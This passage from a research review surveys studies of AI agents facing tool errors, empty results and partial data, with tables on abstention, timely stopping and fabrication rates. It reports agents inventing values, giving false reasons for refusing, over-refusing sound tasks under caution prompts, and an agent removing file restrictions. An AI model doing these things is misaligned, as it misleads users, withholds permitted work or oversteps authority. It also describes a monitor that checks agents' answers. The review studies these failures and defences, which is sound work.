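| DeepSeek V4 Pro, strong | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 1.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no added instruction | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 1.73 |
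| Claude Opus 4.7, mild | 65.9% | 87.7% | 55.5% | 1.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strong | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 1.77 |

The strong instruction raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from one of the lowest to above the best score without an instruction. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't just become more reluctant to act; they also got better at telling sound tasks from ones they should decline. But the researchers knew all eight scenarios when they wrote the instruction, so they told the models what to look for. A developer who can't predict what will go wrong may gain less. Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and both instructions made it decline too many sound tasks without clearly improving its ability to tell which ones to decline.

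Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found an even larger drop in task completion for some models. They told seven models to pause when a required detail, a confirmation of the current state or the user's approval was missing. On 24 safe tasks in which the user had supplied everything, including explicit approval, GPT-4o completed 19 without the instruction and one with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 11 to 15 with the instruction. The small number of safe tasks makes these results imprecise, but GPT-4o's fall is too large to dismiss. They recommend that software also enforce these checks.

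Giving agents the option to stop may not be enough. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) let 12 models quit in 144 high-stakes scenarios. The agents still showed a "compulsion to act", and their safety improved substantially more when the prompt explained when to quit.

The harness can matter as much as the prompt. In *AgentAbstain*, Kimi K2.5 passed 33.5% of pairs in the OpenClaw harness and 45.4% in OpenAI's Agents SDK, mainly because it completed more of the sound tasks. That gain is about as large as the gap between the third-placed and twelfth-placed models in the main results. Moving Claude Opus 4.7 to OpenClaw raised its score on altered tasks from 79.0% to 92.2% and lowered its score on sound ones from 76.1% to 69.5%, although the service that supplied the model may also have changed. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 changed by less than three points on every measure. A benchmark score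 therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and a developer who uses a different harness should retest the model there.

### Stopping in time

An agent can make the right decision too late. For instance, an agent that searches an online shop for another twenty steps before reporting that a product does not exist has wasted time and money, even if its final reply is correct. *AgentAbstain* only partly measures this delay. In the three scenarios that depend on tool results, agents that successfully abstained made an average of 0.5 to 2.7 tool calls after the problem appeared, depending on the model. Some of those calls may have been sensible checks on the problem.

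*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) focuses on when agents stop. Its test has more than 28,000 tasks, adapted from WebShop, a simulated online shop; Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks; and AbstentionBench. Some tasks are impossible because the instruction is incomplete or rests on a false premise. Others become impossible because of something in the environment, such as a missing product. The paper distinguishes timely stopping, soon after the agent has the evidence it needs, from delayed stopping. Timely recall is the rate at which an agent stops in time when it should stop. The paper's method, CONVOLVE, raised one model's timely recall on WebShop from 26.7 to 57.4.

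This is a large gain, but recall doesn't penalise needless stopping. The tasks also aren't matched in pairs, which makes it harder to rule out a general increase in caution. Even with CONVOLVE, the model failed to stop in time on more than 40% of the tasks where it should have stopped.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents foresee their own failure. They recorded complete runs by GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B on puzzles, searches, software repairs and warehouse planning. They then showed each model its own run up to a given step and asked it to estimate how much more of the budget it would need or declare the task impossible. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

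Although these warnings came late, stopping a run at the first "impossible" verdict would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant, the most cautious model by this measure, would have saved the most tokens but also produced the most false alarms per estimate. Savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on searches, which usually ended before a warning came.

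The warnings came in answer to a separate question, so they don't show what the agents had recognised while working. A run may also fail because the agent lacks skill, even when all the information is available. Some unproductive runs have no obvious moment to stop. *DynSTEER* (2026) reviewed agents' progress during software tasks. In two thirds of the runs it stopped, the agents were still exploring and repairing code but getting no closer to a solution. Stopping these and other failing runs saved 8.4% of all steps.

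Stopping an agent too early can also waste energy. *AgentStop* (2026) tried to predict from an agent's first few steps whether its run would fail. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the predictor's AUROC was only 0.6 to 0.7 after four or five steps. On simple factual questions, stopping the least promising runs still reduced wasted energy by 25%, with less than a 5% loss in useful results. On a harder set of questions, stopping as many runs as possible at that stage reduced the savings, because some of those runs would have succeeded and the energy already used on them was wasted.

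## What agents do with tool errors, empty results and partial data

A failed tool call may return an error message, an empty result, or partial data that looks complete. An error message makes the failure clear. In the other two cases, the agent has to work out whether anything went wrong.

### What an empty list can mean

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent about an order, and the order search returns `{"results": []}`. This empty result has at least four possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

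| What happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The shop has no such order | Tell the customer so |
| The agent searched for a customer's name in a field that holds order numbers | Correct the query and search again |
| The agent's account does not have permission to see the order | Report that it lacks access |
| The database timed out, and the tool's code turned the error into an empty list | Try again or report the fault |

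tianpan.co's *No Results Is Not Absence* adds an out-of-date index as another cause. A new order might take 90 seconds to reach the copy of the database that the agent searches, and a customer who asks in the meantime will hear that the shop has no record of it.

An explicit error shows an agent that it lacks information, but an empty list may not. The agent can answer "We have no such order", which is complete and often correct, so it has little reason to stop. How often that answer is wrong depends partly on how many real orders the search misses. Suppose customers ask about 1,000 orders, 900 of them real, and the search misses 5% of the real ones. It will return 145 empty lists, 45 of them (31%) for orders that exist.

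*SilentProbe* found that a commercial people-search service returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error in either case. In 41% of the 94 test runs that ended with zero rows, agents told the user that nothing matched, and in 12% they invented a figure. One model gave a figure of 5 to 7 million engineers at US companies, although the tool had returned nothing. For one search field, listing the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description cut these failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose service they used to reach the tools.

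The ambiguity also makes fabrication harder to measure. Singh counted a reply as fabrication if it presented an unusable payload as a genuine finding, such as "no transactions found". Under the neutral prompt, 56.6% of valid replies did so. But a working database also returns an empty list when there are no transactions. The fabrication label is easier to defend for a payload that held only the message "errorcode_x74" and no data field. The two GPT models misread that payload as an absence of data more often than any other.

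An agent's "no" is justified only if there is evidence that it searched in the right places. *GroundEval* (2026), a test of agents, asks questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. If the correct answer is "no", the agent must give that answer and also have checked the places where the report would be. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends labelling each lookup as resolved, empty, failed or out of date. An empty lookup then counts as a "no" only if the source's coverage is good enough.

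### An empty list compared with an explicit message

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested several ways of reporting a failed search. They took 557 questions, hid every Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, and varied what the search tool returned. The next table averages the results for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| What the search tool returned | Abstention |
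|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| The code NULL_RESULT | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation that the search found nothing reliable | 83.7% |
| The code, the explanation and a suggestion to search again or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

Models thus abstained much more often after an empty list than after irrelevant passages, which search tools commonly return when they have nothing better. They abstained even more often after a message that explained the failure. The gap between the empty list and the message was largest for Haiku on real search queries, where it abstained on 25.3% of questions after an empty list and 69.6% after the message with the suggestion.

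Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored these messages and answered from memory. They abstained on only 3.2% of questions after the explained message. They abstained on 17.3% when the system prompt told them to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence, even though the tool still returned irrelevant passages. After the explained message, Opus 5.5 answered correctly about 45% of the time and wrongly about 47%, though the automatic scoring probably counted some correct answers as wrong. The ordinary prompt didn't forbid answering from memory, so the correct answers may have been useful to the user. But the wrong answers show that Opus often answered even when its memory was unreliable.

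### Nine faults in real files and databases

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) covers a wider range of faults. Its agents worked with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, so trying to open a forbidden file, for example, produced a real operating-system error. The minimum number of tool calls for each of the 30 tasks ranged from two to seven. Each task had a known answer and another way to reach it if a tool failed.

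In each run, a fault affected the first call to a chosen tool. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up half the time when the agent retried, and the other six types of fault persisted. Four agents each did 525 runs with faults, 2,100 in total. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known answer.

The agents reached the correct answer in 45.6% of runs. In 17.3%, they fabricated an answer, stating a wrong or unsupported value as fact. The remaining 37.1% were "honest failures", which include both runs with no answer and runs where the agent reported that the data was unavailable. The last column of the next table shows fabrications as a share of the runs that didn't reach the correct answer.

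| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, of unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |

Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek, but about half of Haiku's failed runs ended in fabrication, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek's. An agent's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves when it fails.

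The type of fault also made a large difference.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, of unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data presented as complete | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 37% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 33% |
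| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 20% |
| Command ended with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 27% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 14% |

Agents fabricated about equally often after malformed output and after denied permission. But they could rarely complete a task after a denial, so they had many more opportunities to fabricate in those cases and usually didn't.

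Partial data was by far the worst fault, and its 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the problem. In 17 of the 324 runs the agent never made the affected call, and in another 84 the fault had nothing to alter, for instance because the database returned a single row. If none of those 101 runs ended in fabrication, the rate in the other 223 was about 56%.

Not all of these answers are fabrications in the sense used in this report. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually 48,750. The agent added correctly but wrongly assumed that it had all the rows. In some web responses, the fault changed the size of the numbers instead of removing rows, which an agent might be unable to detect without a second source.

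Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the choice of model. In their analysis, fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and model choice explained 3.8%. That supports their conclusion, but both figures are small, so most of the variation came from other sources, such as differences between tasks.

### Changing only the payload

Different faults affect different tools and tasks, so comparing faults doesn't isolate the effect of what the tool returns. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on 27 tasks, varying only what the tool returned while keeping the affected tool, the moment of failure and its persistence the same.

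| Payload | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Compared with partial data, a denial mainly led to more correct answers, while the share of honest failures barely changed. Agents presumably looked for another source when an error showed that the first was unavailable. An explicit error can thus prevent fabrication without making agents abstain more often.

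The empty result was slightly worse than the denial, as its ambiguity would suggest, but the difference of 3.8 percentage points could easily be chance, since each figure comes from 324 runs. Partial data had a much larger effect, which is less likely to be chance. That effect also fits the finding by Sethi and colleagues that agents were more honest about failures that the tool reported.

The effect varied between models. DeepSeek fabricated answers in 25% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in none when it explicitly reported that the data was unavailable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 37% and 33%. Clearer errors can't do much to stop a model like this from fabricating.

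### Accepting faulty data on first contact

Kaynar and colleagues call their explanation "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data the first time it appears and builds an answer on it. In the alternative they considered, agents fabricate after repeated failed attempts, when their context is full of errors and they are running out of steps. To compare these explanations, they counted how often agents retried a visibly failing call when the fault persisted.

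| Retries of the same failing call | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% |

Agents that kept retrying usually ended by honestly reporting failure, which is evidence against the idea that frustration causes fabrication. The table is weaker evidence that accepting data too quickly causes fabrication. Partial and malformed payloads don't visibly fail, so those runs are all counted in the first row, however carefully the agent examined the data. Without them, the fabrication rate in that row would be roughly 14%, close to the 11.9% in the next row. For denied permissions and missing logins, the rate was between 11% and 15% regardless of the number of retries.

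In 554 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data (91%), the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The agent repeated the call more often in only 55 runs, too few to show whether checking again would have helped. Both faults persisted, so an identical call would have returned faulty data again, and the agent would have needed another source to find the error.

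The outcome alone doesn't show whether an agent could have noticed the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same result even though only one agent later saw data that contradicted the error. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning in writing before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. This suggests that agents sometimes have evidence of a fault, and that written reasoning gave them a chance to notice that a result looked incomplete.

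This is compatible with the finding that reasoning training can make models abstain less, because the models here kept the same training and lost only their written reasoning.

### An honesty prompt and a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first was a short addition to the prompt telling the agent to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. The second was a monitor that used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error had appeared, Sonnet reviewed each later step and could advise the agent, for example to stop repeating a call that would never work. The monitor also checked the final answer:

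1. If the task asked for a total, an average or a count, code recalculated it from the rows the agent had retrieved.
2. Code looked for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objected if none of them appeared there.
3. If the answer contained no value to check, the monitor asked the agent to restate its result.
4. In the remaining cases, Sonnet checked only whether the agent had answered the question it was asked.

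After an objection, the agent could revise its answer once.

| Condition | Correct | Fabricated, all faults | Fabricated, partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Honesty prompt | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| Monitor without the fourth check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |

The honesty prompt worked best when the tool reported an error. It reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% when permission was denied and from 13% to 7% when the tool required a login. The prompt made no clear difference with partial data, presumably because the agents hadn't detected that anything was missing.

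The monitor did better overall, but it had the same weakness. If an agent adds up half a table, the code can reproduce the total from the same half, so the answer passes. The step-by-step review didn't help much either, because it started only after an error, and partial data doesn't cause one. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the monitor never acted.

Some of the monitor's benefit may have come from a stronger model's advice rather than from checking. The weakest agents gained most, with Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct answers rising from 19% to 39%. Haiku's share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points, while its fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points. The step-by-step review also added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs of about 11 steps.

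The monitor still worked clearly better with code running most of the final checks than in its early version, which used a language model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. Of that version's 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between the two.

### Making missing data visible

Since neither remedy did much for partial data, the tool's output may have to show that something is missing. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an archive search that matched 4,772 documents and returned 20. The model gave the correct total when the output began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents", but gave the total as 20 when the output began "Found 20 document(s)".

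The same problem arises when a lookup returns only its first match. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) explains that the output is identical whether one record matches or two. An agent asked to update a customer's record might therefore change the wrong customer's record, unless the tool also returns a count or a full list of the matches.

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, looked for undisclosed omissions in 15 scientific tools that an agent used through the ToolUniverse toolkit. They confirmed 91 failures, including 52 in the tools' own APIs and 25 in the code that connects those APIs to the agent. One API left out the predicted activity of antimicrobial peptides, although the tool's website displays it. The agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a rejected login, but often didn't mention that results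 might be truncated. The researchers chose tools with suspected faults, so the total doesn't show how common such failures are.

### Errors that help an agent recover

An explicit error is most useful when the agent can act on it. Akash and Gupta tested this in *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent* for calls to tools that don't exist. Yin and colleagues found that reasoning training can make such calls more common. Akash and Gupta's software compares each proposed call with the list of available tools. If the tool isn't on the list, the software returns a structured "tool_not_found" reply and lets the model try once more.

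Six sizes of the open model Qwen3 invented 14 of 973 tool calls without this reply and none of 945 with it. A version of the reply that didn't list the real tools also produced no invented calls in 253 attempts with Qwen3-8B, so Akash and Gupta attribute the effect to the reply's structured form. This is modest evidence, because even the original overall rate would produce only about four invented calls in 253 attempts. Five Anthropic models invented no tools in 2,599 calls even without the reply, so it could not reduce their error rate. In a test of only 60 cases, it slightly lowered their success under strict scoring.

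*ToolRLA* (2026) used a similar "unknown_tool" error that listed the valid names, along with a list of tools in the prompt and training examples of recovery. Invented calls fell from about 8% to under 1%. The result doesn't show how much each change contributed, and further reinforcement learning took place between the two measurements.

Error messages can also make agents give up too soon. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, gave five OpenAI models tasks in which a tool call failed. When a login had expired, the agents recovered in 82% of runs if the error message gave only the cause. Adding an instruction to run a terminal command, which the agents could not do, lowered this to 45%. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, although it had a login tool that would have fixed the problem. In its final message, it often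 left the repair to the user.

The models reacted similarly to rate limits, which restrict how often a program can call a service. Only 6% of runs recovered after the message "Wait before retrying", compared with 88% when the message also named the call to repeat. The agents had no way to wait, so stopping was a reasonable response to the first message, although an immediate retry would have worked in the experiment. A message that stops an agent from making up an answer can also stop it from finishing a task it could have completed.

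Yet recovery isn't always desirable. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek's success after a denied permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. In a real system, someone may have restricted the file on purpose, and an agent that removed the restriction would exceed its authority.

### Ignoring a result that has arrived

An agent can also go wrong when the tool works. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks, 750 of which required a tool. In those 750, the tool returned a value that differed from what the model was likely to remember, so the answer showed whether the model had used the result. Grok-4.3 did best, calling the tool and using its result correctly in 86.3% of cases. It failed to call the tool in 11.8% and ignored the returned value in 1.7%. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the value in 30.4%.

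Soni found that models ignored tool results at a median rate of 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity, after leaving out two Llama models that called tools almost indiscriminately. The finance tasks involved figures such as share prices, for which a model may already have a plausible value in memory.

The test treats the tool's value as correct, but the model can't be sure it is. The suspicion that leads a model to question a surprising share price might also have helped Kaynar and colleagues' agents detect partial or altered data. Training a model only to trust tool results could therefore improve its score on this test while making it more likely to accept faulty data.

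## Requiring the model to report whether retrieval succeeded

Developers can't always change a tool so that it reports its own failures, but they can require the model to report them. Sethi and colleagues tested an instruction that makes the model write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. Dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, a much larger drop than from telling the model to check the tool's output. But every tool call in the experiment failed, so the experiment didn't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data.

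### A tool that never returns the answer

The test has 1,024 items, split evenly across 16 fictional domains such as banking, staff records and flights. Each item requires an exact value that the model can get only from a tool. The software forces the model to call the tool on its first turn, allows further calls on the next two turns and then forbids them. Every call returns the same unusable payload, so retrying doesn't help.

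A second model then gives each reply one of four labels. The examples below are for account ACCT-88213-K, where the tool returned #Zx!! instead of the balance.

| Label | Example reply | Dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Gives no balance because the service returned an unreadable value | No |
| Unfaithful refusal | Claims to be unable to look up account balances | Yes |
| Hedged | Gives #Zx!! as the balance but warns that it may be corrupted | No |
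| Fabrication | Gives a balance of $4,182.30, or gives #Zx!! without a warning | Yes |

The judge found only one hedged reply in 5,111 responses, so hedging hardly affects the results. The fabrication label covers both nonsensical and plausible values, and the dishonest rate counts them equally. A user who reads that the balance is #Zx!! will see that something is wrong, but an invented $4,182.30 looks like a real balance.

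The main results cover 688 of the items. In the other 336, the question asks for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so the response "I can't look this up" is accurate. The judge often labelled such refusals unfaithful anyway. A person checked a sample and found that all 10 of the refusals labelled unfaithful on these items were mislabelled.

### Failures with and without an error status

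The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its deployment prompt included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned, and a neutral prompt omitted it. The next table shows the dishonest rate for each kind of failure, with 86 items per kind.

| Payload | Status | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| [REDACTED] in place of the value | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value, such as #Zx!! | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
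| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Under the deployment prompt, the model replied dishonestly to none of the 172 signalled failures and to 97 of the 516 unsignalled ones (18.8%). Sethi and colleagues conclude that the status accounts for almost all the variation. The status clearly matters, but the rate of dishonest replies also varied greatly among the unsignalled failures. The redacted and corrupted payloads, which both leave text where the value should be, accounted for 59 of the 97 dishonest replies. Kaynar and colleagues also found that fabrication depended on the payload's content. A more direct test would keep [REDACTED] in the answer field and change only the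 status from "ok" to "error".

The 8.1% for empty results is far below the 56.6% fabrication rate that Singh found, perhaps partly because Sethi and colleagues asked for single values that should exist, such as a balance. That makes it harder for a model to present an empty result as a finding.

### Three instructions compared

Sethi and colleagues tried five added instructions on half of the domains and tested the best one on the other half. They report results for three of the five on all 688 items. Two of these tell the model to check that the payload contains what the user asked for, and the third requires the status line. The last column compares each item with the same item under the deployment prompt.

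| Instruction | Dishonest replies | Rate | Items improved / worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment prompt alone | 97 | 14.10% | – |
| Verification added to the deployment prompt | 45 | 6.54% | 67 / 15 |
| Verification in place of the instruction to rely on the tool | 31 | 4.51% | 73 / 7 |
| Status line added to the deployment prompt | 6 | 0.87% | 92 / 1 |

The two verification instructions swapped ranks under a different test procedure, so it is unclear whether removing the instruction to rely on the tool helps. The 688 items include the domains used to choose the status line. This overlap may inflate the status line's result slightly, but it is too small an effect to explain the line's lead.

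The status-line instruction requires the model to write FAILED whenever the tool has not returned a usable value. The failures it lists are errors, empty results, nulls, redacted values, unreadable text and data in the wrong form. The model must give its answer on the next line.

Sethi and colleagues think the line works because it gives the model a permitted alternative to answering. The verification instructions don't provide one, so a model that checks the payload and finds no balance is still under instruction to answer from the tool. The line's position may also help. A model generates each token from the text so far, so after writing FAILED it would have to contradict itself to state a balance. Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, also puts a verdict block before the answer, but it requires training.

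On this account, most of the original errors were failures to follow instructions. With the status line, the same model replied honestly on 92 of the 97 items it had previously got wrong, so it could recognise those payloads as unusable. But the instruction also described unusable payloads, so the model may not have recognised all of them before.

### Prompts from agent frameworks

Sethi and colleagues added the same instruction to the system prompts of three open-source agent frameworks.

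| System prompt | Without the status line | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' deployment prompt | 14.10% | 0.87% | 94% |
| CrewAI (eight domains) | 28.29% | 6.09% | 78% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% | 73% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% | 52% |

They conclude that the defence does not depend on the surrounding framework. It did help with every prompt, but with some much more than others. The fairest comparison is between the smolagents and deployment prompts, which were tested on the same 688 items with the same procedure. About 40 dishonest replies remained with the smolagents prompt, compared with 6 for the deployment prompt.

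CrewAI's prompt had the highest dishonest rate before the change and, according to Sethi and colleagues, is the firmest in requiring a final answer. The framework also adds instructions that a developer may not know about. According to CrewAI's *Customizing Prompts*, when a developer requests structured output, the default prompt requires the agent's final answer to contain only the specified format. A separate status line would break that rule, so the developer could make the status a field within the format or override the default prompt, which CrewAI allows.

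The experiment used the frameworks' prompts without the rest of their software. It therefore doesn't show how each framework would process the extra line.

### Reading the line with software

Because the line has a fixed form, the harness can find it with a simple text search. The harness could continue only when the line reads OK, and otherwise retry the tool or send the case to a person.

Sethi and colleagues found that 99.69% to 99.89% of the replies marked FAILED were honest reports. When the model left the line out, it fabricated in 45.8% to 49.1% of replies, so a missing line was a strong warning. But these figures apply only to failed calls. In ordinary use, most calls succeed, and many replies without the line would be correct.

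Singh had proposed a detector that searches for terms such as "privacy" and "restricted" in replies to empty or malformed payloads. Under a neutral prompt it raised no false alarms, but it missed the only invented refusal, in which the model blamed the limitations of its functions. The status line doesn't depend on particular words, but it can't replace the detector entirely, because some replies in Sethi and colleagues' experiment gave a false reason for the failure after a correct FAILED line. A developer could have the software discard the text after FAILED and show the user a standard message.

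The software could also write the label itself. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (Shanto and Ramanan, 2026) describes an agent that handles cryptographic proofs about clinical data. Code adds a label to each of the agent's replies, which the model can't change. However, the label "Backed by CoSMeTIC prover" can appear on a reply based on a tool call even if the call failed. A label written by code is therefore no more informative about failure than one written by the model, unless the code also checks the payload.

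### Good data marked as failed

This benchmark has no usable payloads, so a model that always wrote FAILED and reported a failed lookup would get a perfect score. It is also impossible to measure a false-alarm rate, and therefore to calculate d′ or tell whether the status line improved the model's judgement or only made it more likely to report a failure.

Even a low false-alarm rate could make most failure warnings false, because failed lookups are usually a small minority. Suppose 200 of 10,000 lookups fail, and the model marks 99% of those as failed, along with 3% of the successful ones. It would write FAILED 492 times, and 294 of those warnings (60%) would be false.

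When Ling and colleagues gave models solvable logic problems, the models often chose "Unknown". In 40.6% of those cases, a separate classifier judged that the model's written reasoning had reached the correct answer. The status line would probably cause fewer false alarms, because checking whether a field contains a balance is much easier than solving a logic problem.

*When Tools Lie* (2026) measured false alarms directly by giving maths agents correct tool outputs. When the agents had to reflect on each output, Haiku and Sonnet each rejected a correct one in 1 of 31 trials (3.2%). Neither did so when checking was optional. With so few trials, the true rates are uncertain.

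The status-line instruction counts every empty result as a failure, so a model that follows it literally would report a failed lookup even when a customer has no open orders. A third value, such as EMPTY, would let the software handle these cases separately.

The model can also write OK when the data is wrong. In one *SilentProbe* run, a model kept getting zero rows, so it removed the search filter and got a count of 42,619,384 unfiltered rows. That count looks usable but doesn't answer the user's question. The same problem arises when half a table is presented as the whole table. Sethi and colleagues didn't test this kind of partial data, and an honesty prompt didn't help with it in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment.

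### One model and a related judge

The status-line results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Sethi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, but only with the neutral, deployment and verification prompts. The instruction to rely on the tool raised fabrication in all three models, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The verification prompt lowered it in all three, though the drop was statistically significant in only two.

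Newer models may respond differently. In the experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, an instruction in the system prompt raised average abstention by only about 8 percentage points in two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, far less than the search tool's own message did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded more to the instruction. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence that works for one model will work for its successor.

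The original experiment has also become harder to repeat. Google's changelog (2026) dates the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to June 2025. Google began redirecting requests for that model to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on December 1, 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the replies, now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The judge came from the same family as the model it judged, and language models tend to favour text that resembles their own. One person checked 30 of its labels and agreed with 94.4% of those on the main set of items. The judge also found all 10 fabrications in the sample. This suggests the judge can be trusted on large differences, but 30 labels are too few to measure how often it errs when the true rate is below 1%. The judge could also read the status line, and a correct FAILED may have made it more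 likely to label the rest of the reply honest.

### Whether the fixed line or its wording matters

The status line is itself a prompt instruction. It permits the model to report a failure, describes what counts as one, and requires a fixed line before the answer. Neither verification instruction mentions a failure state, so the comparison doesn't show how much each of these three changes contributed.

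The list of failures can't explain the whole drop in dishonest replies, because it doesn't mention outdated or cut-off data. Those two kinds of payload produced 19 dishonest replies under the deployment prompt. With the status line, only 6 remained across all eight kinds, so the instruction must also have helped with failures that weren't on the list.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested the effect of structure more closely by giving 13 models the same questions and changing only the format of the answer. In one set, a social media post showed 12,400 likes and the number of replies, but not what the replies said. The model had to describe people's reactions in prose, in a form whose fields could be left null or marked "insufficient_evidence", or in a form that required a value in every field. The table shows how often six of the models fabricated a reaction.

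| Model | Prose | Form with a way to abstain | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results fit Sethi and colleagues' explanation very well. It almost always abstained when the form allowed it and always fabricated when the form did not. Opus and Haiku had low fabrication rates on the strict form mainly because they refused to fill it in, which ordinary software would treat as an error.

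But eight of the nine open models fabricated at least 92% of the time even when they could mark a field "insufficient_evidence". Most of them also fabricated in prose, so they may not have recognised that the replies were missing. Usman's results therefore leave open the possibility that Sethi and colleagues' description of failure was responsible for much of the effect. The comparison is imperfect because Usman put the option to abstain inside the answer fields, while the status line comes first and is separate from the answer.

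The format can also override an instruction. When the models answered in prose, telling them not to infer people's sentiment cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With the strict form, the same instruction had no effect on four of the six models tested.

To separate structure from wording, researchers could add the elements of the status line one at a time:

| Prompt | Permits a failure report | Describes what counts as failure | Requires a fixed first line |
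|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | No | No | No |
| Verification with permission | Yes | No | No |
| Full description in ordinary prose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bare status line | Yes | No | Yes |
| Original status line | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the full description in prose worked as well as the original status line, the wording would explain the improvement, and the fixed line would be useful mainly because software can read it. If the prose version did clearly worse, the structure itself would explain some of the improvement. Comparing the bare line with the original would show the effect of the description.

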